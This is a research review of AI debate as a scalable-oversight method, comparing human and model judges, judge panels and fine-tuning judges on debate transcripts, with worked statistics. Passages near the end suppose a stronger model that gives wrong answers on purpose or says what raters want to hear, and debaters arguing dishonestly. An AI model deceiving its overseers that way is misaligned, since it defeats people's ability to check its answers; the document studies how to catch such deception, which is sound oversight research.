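Most debate experiments use a weaker model as the judge in place of a person. If debate doesn't help that judge, the cause may be the use of a model rather than debate itself. Carro and colleagues tested both people and models as judges of debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate made people more accurate but didn't help most of the models. However, the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, and the two that improved most eliminated at least as large a share of their errors as people did.

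Model judges may not be good stand-ins for human ones. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which the person who started the thread said whether a reply had changed their mind. Models gave less weight to emotional appeals than those people did, and more to signs of credibility. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that researchers define and score judgements inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's ratings reflect human ones. These doubts apply to positive results as well as null ones, since a debate that persuades a model of the truth might not persuade a person.

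### The same debates for people and models

Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people on ten topics, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten narrower questions, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words.

One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. This debate gives the decisive fact to a judge who hasn't heard of Concorde, but adds little for one who already knows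 about it.

In the main condition, 92 people answered a question, read one debate and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The answers that people changed are the best evidence that debate helped:

| Protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
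|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but it changed right and wrong answers about equally often. After a debate, people were more than three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

The improvement with debate has a p-value of 0.028 after adjustment for the number of tests in the study. An unadjusted test on the 19 corrections and 4 reversals gives about 0.003. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 26 percentage points.

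After the debate, however, people gave only 53 right answers out of 92, which is not significantly better than a coin toss (p ≈ 0.2) or than the consultancy group's final score (p ≈ 0.3). The debate group had started ten points below the consultancy group, partly because more of its members held the wrong general belief about their topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those members improved from 20% to 44% correct, so most of them still chose the false statement after the debate.

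The first answer is close to direct QA, but it isn't a separate control group. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so some of the debate group's gain could come from thinking about the question again. This is less likely because the consultancy group also answered twice and didn't improve, but bad advice from consultants could have cancelled out a gain from rethinking the question.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over, by asking 89 people a different question on the same topic afterward. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the main condition, but this was not significantly above chance either. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to show whether the benefit carries over.

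### How much could each judge improve?

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight models. The table shows the models' results when the researchers gave them no beliefs beforehand. The last column gives the percentage change in the number of wrong answers from before the debate to after it.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 | −28% |
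| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 | +43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 | +45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 | +30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | <.01 | +90% |

GPT-5.2 started with only 15% of its answers wrong, so it could not have gained 16 points. Both it and Gemini 3 Flash removed a larger share of their errors than people did, though for Gemini 3 Flash that amounts to only six corrected answers.

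A high starting score can't explain why the three small models all got worse, because they had plenty of room to improve. Much of their error came from a tendency to pick whichever side argued first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side argued first and 42.4% when it argued second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

The prompts also make the models' scores before and after the debate hard to compare. Before the debate, the models had to give only an answer and a confidence rating. Afterwards, they had to reason step by step, which could have raised accuracy even without a debate. The published verdict prompt also restricted judges to their earlier answer and the arguments, excluding their general knowledge. That restriction could lower the accuracy of a model that was right 85% of the time because it knew the facts.

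Carro and colleagues told half of the model judges to hold a true general belief and half a false one, to bring the models' starting scores closer to people's. The five larger models then started at 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points (p < .001) and GPT-4o gained 7.1 (p = .022), while the other three changed by less than two points. People still gained more, but a model instructed to hold a belief is a poor match for a person who holds it. GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, perhaps because they were following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

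Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' earlier results fit this, since people and models both gained 28 points when neither could read the story. If this is right, the people in the newer study were in a similar position to those judges, even though nobody had hidden a text from them.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with stronger opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed statements such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim and could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, that the judges could not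 consult.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. People and model judges both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy was most harmful when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 49% of those judges kept their answer.

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is less certain than the number of sessions suggests. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their starting accuracy was only about two points higher, but careful readers may also learn more from a debate.

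Model judges did about as well as people in this study. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it received a participant's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. These are final scores, so they don't show whether models gained as much from the debates as people did.

Similar accuracy doesn't make a model a good stand-in, either. GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree in

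$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of cases. The model therefore predicted individual human verdicts only about ten points better than an unrelated judge of the same accuracy. Adding the participant's beliefs did not raise agreement in debates, which was 66.1%. The persona made the model more accurate than the person it was supposed to imitate.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and combined their answers afterwards. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both). The weighted result was the highest accuracy people reached under any protocol, but it was only two more correct panels than majority voting produced.

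Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. Individuals in the pooled sample were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so a panel of three would be right about 66% of the time. People who talked the debate over in small groups did not become more accurate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they did become more confident.

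People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When they were at least 75% confident in a verdict, they were right 74% of the time. But copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so weighting their votes by confidence can make a panel's verdicts worse.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of Claude judges, and increasing their size from three to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), because judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer even when their own answer was right. But discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006).

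Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and even different models share many of them. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes on language-inference tasks, where a judge decides how one sentence bears on another. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

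$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 32 judges are worth 1.9, and no number of extra judges can bring the total above two.

### Is the models' training to blame?

People learned something from the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, so the transcripts contained useful arguments. When a model does worse after reading such debates, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions. That is a reason to try training judges, and it fits Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that models are not used to judging debates.

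But the contrast doesn't show that a lack of training is the cause, because people also knew less about the topics and worked under different instructions. Carro and colleagues trained none of their judges on debates, yet GPT-5.2 improved. Training might fix the small models' preference for the first argument, but a developer could also reduce its effect by collecting verdicts with the arguments in both orders.

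A cleaner test would use questions that people and models get wrong about equally often without help, and would give both the same instructions. It would also compare each model's gain from debate before and after training. Even if trained models gained as much as people, researchers would still need human judges to test whether debate helps people, because a model trained to judge debates well may judge less like an ordinary person.

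## Why might fine-tuning judges on debates close the gap?

The judges in the 2024 studies that found null results had not been trained to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a key challenge for later work was to beat direct QA, and suspected that this might be possible through "some limited fine-tuning of judges on the debate judging task". They did not train any judges themselves or specify how much fine-tuning would count as limited.

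They reasoned from how developers make chat models. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good responses and on human ratings, and choose between fine-tuning methods partly by benchmark scores. Most benchmarks consist of questions, and most users also ask questions. Judging a debate with discernment probably resembles this training less. If so, the 2024 experiments compared a task the model had been trained for with one it had not, and some training in judging debates should raise the debate score considerably while adding little to the direct QA score.

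The evidence for this is indirect, because Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often models encounter debates in training. Their judges' position bias, and their strongest judge's failure to recognise correct refutations on the logic problems, could come from a lack of practice or a lack of ability. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved with debate even without such fine-tuning.

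The simplest way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer gives the judge a question $q_i$ with its answer options and a debate transcript $d_i$, then adjusts the judge's weights $\theta$ to make the correct answer $y_i$ more probable. Over $n$ debates, training minimises

$$L_{\text{debate}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i, d_i).$$

The label $y_i$ gives only the right answer. It doesn't show how a careful judge would have reached it from the transcript.

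### A judge trained from the start

The idea of training judges predates the null results. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes a draft research agenda that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham wrote for work at Anthropic and New York University. Under their plan, the judge would be "explicitly and extensively trained" on debates about questions whose answers the experimenters know, and the debaters would be trained at the same time.

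Bowman and Lanham's agenda depends on training more than the original proposal did. Irving and colleagues wanted the debate to narrow to one small claim, so that the judge only had to be right about that claim. Bowman and Lanham instead let the debaters argue freely. The judge weighs the whole transcript and learns from experience which norms of argument lead to accurate verdicts. The judge can also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case, which is meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments.

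The plan also covers human judges. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes a person who gets feedback on whether their verdicts are right in subjects where answers can be checked, and then judges debates in a harder subject. Bowman called this transfer "a big open question" and saw no easy way to improve on the 84% accuracy of the university's human debates. Participants had come in for several hours a week over several months, but judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6–7% of the questions.

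Whether judges need to be fine-tuned "extensively" or need only "limited" fine-tuning depends on what they have to learn. If a judge only has to get used to the format, a few hundred debates on almost any subject might be enough, but it may need far more if it has to learn which arguments to trust. Julian Michael, who led the human debate experiments, took the second view in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael said that models aren't very good at judging or debating, and expected debate to need as much investment as developers now put into training on human feedback.

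### Other explanations for the null results

Lack of practice is only one possible reason debate failed to beat direct QA. Under other explanations, we would expect training the judge to have different effects.

**The debaters may have no useful knowledge that the judge lacks.** Khan and colleagues explained the failure of GPT-4's debates on GPQA this way, and Elasky and colleagues similarly found that debate helped only when the critic outperformed the judge. If this is the main problem, better debaters would help more than training the judge. Training can stop a poor debate from distracting the judge, but it cannot make the judge more accurate than an equally trained judge who answers alone.

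**The judge may be too weak to follow the arguments.** Kenton and colleagues suggest this about Gemma 7B, and Khan and colleagues suggest it about Claude 2. Khan and colleagues also found that weaker judges were more easily misled by trivial aspects of one side's argument, and that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell significantly after the second round of debate. Training on a few hundred labelled debates probably can't give a judge reasoning ability it lacks, so it should help strong judges more than weak ones.

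However, a longer debate can help even a weak judge. In their 2026 experiments on training debaters, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that letting the proposer answer the critic helped more when the judge was weaker. With that extra turn, a model trained against the weaker judge became nearly as accurate as one trained against the standard judge without the extra turn.

Debaters trained to be honest may argue badly for false answers. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, but it can't easily explain a null result, because weak arguments for false answers should have made debate look better than it is.

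Any reluctance by a debater to argue against its own view probably favoured debate overall, though it could hurt on some questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debater in that study, chose the wrong answer on 16% of the closed questions when answering them itself. On those questions, reluctance would weaken the case for the right answer, when the judge was most likely to need it. On the other 84%, it would weaken the case for the wrong answer.

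It is also unclear how badly models argue against their own views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that such arguments were less persuasive but got higher ratings for quality in side-by-side comparisons.

These causes can coexist, but each would leave a different pattern after training:

| Main cause | Trained debate compared with trained direct QA | What else should help |
|---|---|---|
| Judges lack practice | Clearly better, even on new subjects | A few worked examples |
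| Debaters know nothing useful | No better | More capable debaters |
| The judge can't follow | Little better | A more capable judge |
| Debaters lie badly | Better, until debaters learn to lie well | Debaters without honesty training |

The overlooked refutations on the logic problems count against the second row, at least for that task.

### A fair test needs four scores

A judge fine-tuned on debates could beat the original model's direct QA score even if debate didn't help. Fine-tuning on a dataset can teach a model about the subject, or about quirks in how the dataset's wrong answers are written, and the model could use either without reading a debate.

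The remedy is an equally trained blind judge. The researchers take a second copy of the same model and fine-tune it on the same questions and answers, with the transcripts removed:

$$L_{\text{direct}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i).$$

When the debaters have no hidden text, this second copy is a trained direct-QA judge. Radhakrishnan used such a control with QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Training barely changed the blind judge's accuracy on new questions, from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the judge had learned nothing about the dataset that carried over to them. Other datasets may be easier to exploit. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 experiment on exam questions, also used this control and trained both judges on the same 500 questions.

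A full test has four scores: direct QA and debate, each before and after training. The following numbers are invented:

| | Untrained | Trained on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct QA | 70% | 78% |
| Debate | 71% | 80% |

Researchers who trained only the debate judge would not see the 78%. They would report that debate led direct QA by one point before training and by ten points after it. But training also raised the direct QA score by eight points, so debate's real lead after training is two points. The effect of training on that lead is

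$$(\text{trained debate} - \text{trained direct}) - (\text{untrained debate} - \text{untrained direct}),$$

which here is $(80-78)-(71-70) = 1$ point. If lack of practice were the main problem, the trained direct QA score might instead be 72%, since the model had already practised answering questions. The same formula would then give $(80-72)-(71-70)=7$ points.

This quantity shows whether training helps debate more than it helps direct QA, but not whether debate is more accurate. Suppose that training raises direct QA from 75% to 77% and debate from 65% to 76%. The formula gives $(76-77)-(65-75)=9$ points, yet the judge would still do slightly better without debate. It may only have learned to ignore the debates. That may be why training the judge on debaters of widely varying skill brought no benefit in the 2024 experiment on exam questions. Researchers therefore need to report debate's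 lead after training as well as the change in that lead.

Such a test also needs many questions, because the result combines the errors in four scores. Near 75% accuracy, a score based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 1000} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

If the errors in the four scores were independent, the combined standard error would be twice that of a single score, giving a 95% margin of about ±5 points. Using the same test questions for all four judges usually narrows this margin, but differences between training runs widen it. With the 128 questions per task that Kenton and colleagues used, the margin would be about ±15 points, too wide to detect most plausible effects on a single task.

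### Examples, reasoning and votes

An experimenter can also help an inexperienced judge without fine-tuning, by putting solved debates in the prompt, asking the judge to reason before answering, or taking a majority of several verdicts. Results from these cheaper methods give some indication of whether lack of practice limits judges' performance.

In the hidden-evidence setting, Khan and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, two to four solved examples, each pairing a human debate with the letter of the correct answer, with no explanation. This raised its accuracy by about six points. Four two-option labels hold at most four bits of information, so the judge can't have learned much from them about how to weigh evidence. More likely, the examples made the task clearer or more familiar. Up to four debates that human judges had got wrong worked as well as four chosen at random, so the choice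 of examples also made little difference. These results are the best evidence from prompting that unfamiliarity holds judges back.

But weaker judges didn't benefit. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from examples, and its accuracy fell as the researchers added more. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were mostly weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, found no significant improvement with up to six examples. These results fit a lack of ability better than a lack of practice, but they aren't decisive, because examples also lengthen the prompt. At 150 words per turn, a three-round debate runs to about 900 words, so six examples put about 5,400 words before the debate being judged. A weak model may have trouble with that much text. Fine-tuning can use hundreds of debates without lengthening the prompt.

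Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. They suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning distracts it from the debaters' better reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helped when judges checked the critic's claims. Both findings could be true if checking helps only judges who are good at it. In that case, training a judge to check claims might help even where asking it to reason does not.

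Majority voting worked better, at least with a strong judge. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason through each debate several times, with some randomness in its output, and took the most common verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by about four points, and further votes added nothing. The gain removed 19% of the judge's errors, which implies that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent from one attempt to the next, three votes would have been right

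$$0.79^2 \times (3 - 2 \times 0.79) \approx 89\%$$

of the time, instead of about 83%. So most of the mistakes must have recurred across attempts. Voting can't correct an error that a judge makes every time, whereas training might. This leaves room for fine-tuning to help, though it doesn't show that it would.

None of these gains shows that debate can beat direct QA when the judge sees the whole question. Khan and colleagues' blind judge was close to guessing, so examples or votes could have added little to its score. On closed tasks, direct QA could benefit from the same methods, so a fair comparison would have to apply them to both debate and direct QA.

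### Learning to spot a liar by style

Training may teach a judge to notice how debaters behave instead of following the argument. If debaters who defend falsehoods tend to hedge, concede points or quote less, the judge can lower its training loss by picking up on these habits. Khan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model on the wrong side always gives up. The judge is then right 100% of the time, but the protocol is useless when the model doesn't know which side is wrong.

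Small details of an experiment can also reveal the answer. Khan and colleagues advise using the same prompt for both debaters, because different instructions could produce subtle differences that reveal who is lying. When they prepared debates between people as training data, they deleted the human judge's last question because it often revealed which answer that judge favored. Those judges were usually right, so the model could have copied their choice.

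Comparing the debate judge with an equally trained blind judge does not rule out this problem. The blind judge never sees the debaters' style, so any benefit the debate judge gets from stylistic clues will look like a benefit of debate. To find out whether the debate judge relies on these clues, researchers have to test it on debaters it did not train with, ideally ones trained to win.

A drop in a judge's accuracy with new debaters can still be hard to interpret. In the discussion under the exam-question experiment, a reader pointed out that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates might do worse with weaker debaters simply because their debates looked less familiar. The lower accuracy would then be weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

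### Labels for questions nobody can answer

Supervised fine-tuning needs correct answers, but oversight matters most on questions where nobody has them. Labels are already scarce for hard questions that human experts can answer. The exam-question experiments first tried GPQA, but the dataset was too small to fine-tune a judge on. Writing questions like these takes doctoral-level training, so labels become more expensive as the judge needs more help.

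Records of human verdicts are easier to collect than correct answers, but they are a poor substitute. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that existing datasets rarely record the arguments, the evidence and the judge's reasoning together, and they propose a format for collecting all three. Such data would help researchers study how people decide debates, but a model trained to reproduce those decisions would also learn people's biases. Bowman raised a related worry that people may have blind spots that no amount of feedback removes.

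The usual approach is to train the judge on tasks with labels and hope that its skill transfers. To test this, Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and letting the debaters keep training against its verdicts on a new task. Researchers would use the new task's known answers only for scoring. If debate works, the frozen judge should become more accurate as the debaters learn to argue well about the new subject.

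Whether fine-tuning closes the gap would depend on what the judge lacked. The proposal for limited fine-tuning is attractive because familiarity with debates should carry over from easy subjects to hard ones. Knowledge of a particular subject, or of one group of debaters' habits, would not carry over.

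## What happened when judges were trained on debates?

Judges trained on debates with known answers generally became more accurate. But the proposal for limited fine-tuning was meant to help debate beat direct QA on questions the judge can see in full, and only one published experiment appears to test that closely. In that experiment, trained judges scored four to seven points higher with debate than equally trained judges did alone. It is less clear whether the judges needed practice at judging or only more reasoning than a direct answer allows.

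### Judges who could not read the story

Radhakrishnan ran the earliest of these experiments at Anthropic and reported it in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. It used two-option QuALITY questions, 1,586 for training and 500 for testing. Versions of Claude 2 debated and judged, and only the debaters could read the story. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other. During training, the debater learned to persuade the judge, while the judge learned to pick the right answer from the two arguments. A blind judge was trained on the same questions and answers without seeing the arguments.

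| Training steps | Judge with debate | Blind judge | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The first and last rows contain all four scores needed for a full test. Debate's lead grew by 4.8 points, and because the blind judge got no better at new questions, the increase came from better judging of debates. Radhakrishnan averaged each judge's accuracy over the same set of debaters, so better debaters can't explain it. Stronger debaters also did not clearly make any of the judges more accurate.

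The trained judge was also harder to mislead. All versions of the judge did much worse when the better debater argued for the wrong answer, but the fully trained version's performance dropped the least.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. With only 500 test questions, the margin of error on the 4.8-point improvement could be about ±8 points, and Radhakrishnan reports no significance test. The judge may also have learned some habits that are useful only in this setting, such as giving less weight to quotations that the checking tool had not verified.

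Khan and colleagues trained a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, on 569 of the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. Each training example contained the usual judge's prompt, the transcript and the letter of the correct answer. The training made GPT-3.5 about as accurate as Claude 2.1, which had no such training.

Fine-tuning improved GPT-3.5's judging, whereas adding solved debates to its prompt had not. Before training, it was a poor judge. Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, wrote online that debate gave "no clear signal" of helping GPT-3.5 and that the team "didn't get anywhere" with judges weaker than GPT-4. But even after training, GPT-3.5 only matched a judge that, by Valentine's account, debate helped slightly.

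The training debates were between people, but Khan and colleagues generally tested their model judges on debates between models, so the improvement probably didn't come from recognising particular debaters' habits. GPT-3.5 might instead have learned something about how QuALITY's wrong answers are written. Khan and colleagues didn't train a blind judge to rule this out, although Radhakrishnan's blind judge learned nothing useful from the same dataset.

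### What should the judge learn to write?

Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning before giving an answer. This version did worse than the one trained only on the correct answer letter. They suggest that weighing arguments carefully is difficult for language models, and that copying human reasoning keeps a model from finding a method that suits it better.

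A simpler explanation may be that GPT-3.5 learned from the human judges' mistakes. The judges chose the wrong answer in 16% of the debates in that experiment. If the training set included their reasoning from those debates, GPT-3.5 was trained on arguments for wrong answers, whereas the correct letters contained no such mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require training a judge only on human reasoning that reached the right answer.

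Human verdicts can be useful training labels even when some are wrong. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts, using the human judge's verdict and confidence as the label instead of the correct answer. They estimate that about 10% of the verdicts were wrong. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on transcripts it had not seen.

The judge was trained on human verdicts partly so that its confidence would reflect how likely it was to be right. Training on correct answers pushes a judge toward certainty every time, even when the transcript leaves real doubt, whereas a person can assign a probability such as 65%. Before training, GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time although they were right only half the time. After training, the probability the judge assigned to each debater's name when it named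 the winner closely matched how often that debater was right. The percentage it wrote out was less reliable.

So a judge can learn from human verdicts without anyone knowing the correct answers, at least where people judge well. These verdicts came from debates with verified quotations, in which people were right about nine times in ten. On harder questions, the verdicts would be wrong more often, and the judge would learn more of those mistakes.

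### The closest test of the proposal

None of these judges could read the story, so the experiments don't show whether training helps when the judge sees the whole question. Charlie George, Justin Reppert and Andreas Stuhlmüller tested this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, published on the forum LessWrong in August or September 2024. George worked at Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for researchers.

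The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Each question has ten options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong ones, and two copies of GPT-4o debated that option against the correct one for three turns. The debaters wrote their opening statements independently, and before each later turn, each reasoned privately about what its opponent had said.

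George and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on 500 transcripts labelled with the correct answer. They also fine-tuned a blind judge on the same 500 questions and answers, and tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 new questions. They ran every test debate in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out position bias. In some debates, GPT-4o chose the best of four drafts for each turn.

All the judges in this table had been through that training:

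| Judge | No debate | Debaters are copies of the judge's original model | Debaters are GPT-4o | GPT-4o, best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | 82.85% | – | – |

With GPT-4o as the debater, both weaker judges did better with debate than without it. GPT-3.5 gained 3.95 points from ordinary debates and 6 points from the best-of-four version, while GPT-4o mini gained 6.25 and 6.75. If the scores were independent, the difference between any two would have a standard error of about two points. On that assumption, GPT-3.5's gain from ordinary debates is borderline statistically significant, and the other three gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

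The two judges in each pair differed only in whether they read debates, so the result is evidence that debate can beat direct QA after some limited fine-tuning.

### The score that is missing

The proposal also included the explanation that models had practised answering questions but not judging debates. To test that explanation, researchers need to know how much training changed debate's lead over direct answering, but George and colleagues did not report how well the models answered alone before training.

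The researchers also gave the debates to an untrained GPT-3.5 judge. With every debater they tried, this judge was at best as accurate as the blind judge. They take this to show that fine-tuning is necessary. But the blind judge had been trained on 500 questions from the same dataset and the debate judge had not, so the comparison favours direct QA.

Let $u$ be the untrained GPT-3.5's accuracy with a GPT-4o debate and $d$ its accuracy alone. The effect of training on debate's lead is then

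$$(73.15 - 69.20) - (u - d) = 3.95 - (u - d).$$

The published results are consistent with $u$ being 67% and $d$ being either 69% or 62%. If $d$ was 69%, debate trailed by two points before training and led by four afterwards, as we would expect if the judge had lacked practice. If $d$ was 62%, debate already led by five points before training, and training reduced its lead by about one point.

George and colleagues write that untrained debate failed to improve on direct QA, in line with earlier studies, which points towards the first case. But they give no figures, and may mean the same comparison with the trained blind judge. The missing score would have been the easiest of the four to get, since it only required asking an unmodified GPT-3.5 the 1,000 test questions.

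### Does the judge learn from a stronger model?

As a judge, GPT-3.5 gained only 0.55 points from debates between copies of itself, but 3.95 points from debates between copies of GPT-4o. It could evidently follow better arguments when given them, which is consistent with the hope that a weak judge can draw on a stronger model's ability.

GPT-4o mini, by contrast, gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of itself, about three-quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o's debates. The debaters had no knowledge that the judge lacked, and the judge had access to all the text, so neither extra knowledge nor hidden text explains the improvement.

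One possible explanation is that the debates supplied reasoning that the judge would not have done itself. The blind judge learned to give only an answer, while the debate judge read several pages of argument by models that had first reasoned in private. On a mathematics question, those pages may contain a worked solution, which greatly helps a judge that would otherwise have to answer at once. If so, much of the gain comes from the extra reasoning, which could also be produced without two opponents arguing.

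Other research gives some reason to suspect this. In their 2026 paper on training debaters, Kenton and colleagues cite a finding that debate among models did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The fairest comparison for the debate judge on MMLU-Pro would therefore be a fine-tuned judge that reasons step by step before answering, or one that takes a vote over several attempts, but George and colleagues don't report results for either.

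Extra reasoning can't fully explain GPT-3.5's improvement, since debates between copies of GPT-3.5 were about as long and hardly helped. But those debates may have contained poor reasoning. A single worked solution by GPT-4o might have helped GPT-3.5 just as much as a debate, if GPT-3.5 could rely on the solution being honest.

### Why not just ask GPT-4o?

GPT-4o scored 79.8% when fine-tuned to answer the same questions alone. GPT-4o mini scored 79.25% after reading GPT-4o's debates, so debate closed about 92% of the gap between the two models' unaided scores. For GPT-3.5, debate closed 37% of the gap, or 57% with the best-of-four drafts.

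These are good results for the weaker judges, but the whole procedure is at best about as accurate as asking GPT-4o directly, which costs much less. (The GPT-4o that answered alone was a slightly newer version than the one that debated.) A developer who trusts GPT-4o therefore has no reason to hold the debate. Debate becomes useful when the stronger model might give wrong answers on purpose, or might have learned to say what its raters like to hear. The developer then can't rely on the 79.8% accuracy GPT-4o reached alone, and debate should be measured by how much of the stronger model's knowledge a weaker judge can safely extract.

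The experiment partly resembles that situation, because one of the two debaters always argued for a wrong answer. But GPT-4o did so only because it was instructed to. George and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to be helpful and harmless may argue poorly for answers they know to be false, so a fine-tuned judge may have learned only to detect signs of which answer GPT-4o believed.

A judge that relied only on signs of sincerity would be about as accurate as GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o mini's scores of 79.25% and 79.75% are very close to GPT-4o's 79.8%, but this is weak evidence that it relied on such signs, because a judge that weighed the arguments on their merits would also find it hard to do much better than the debaters. The questions that GPT-4o gets wrong when it answers alone are a better test, because a judge that only detects sincerity should usually get those wrong too.

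Arnesen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their hidden-story experiment by asking a debater which answer it would rather defend. The debater chose correctly 66% of the time. Their judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions where the debater chose correctly, and in 65.7% where it chose wrongly. On the second group, a judge that followed the debater's own view would have scored well below 50%. The evidence is indirect, because the debater was a small model trained to argue rather than to answer, and its choice may not have reflected a firm belief. Still, it shows that a trained judge can do more than detect which debater is sincere.

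### Which debates should the judge learn from?

The judges that succeeded on MMLU-Pro were trained on good debates. When George and colleagues trained judges on debates by models ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the benefit disappeared. They presume the judge learned to ignore the debates.

Learning that would make sense if many of the transcripts were useless, because a judge who sees the whole question can always fall back on its own answer. The ideal judge would recognize the good debates and use only those, but 500 mixed transcripts were apparently not enough to teach this.

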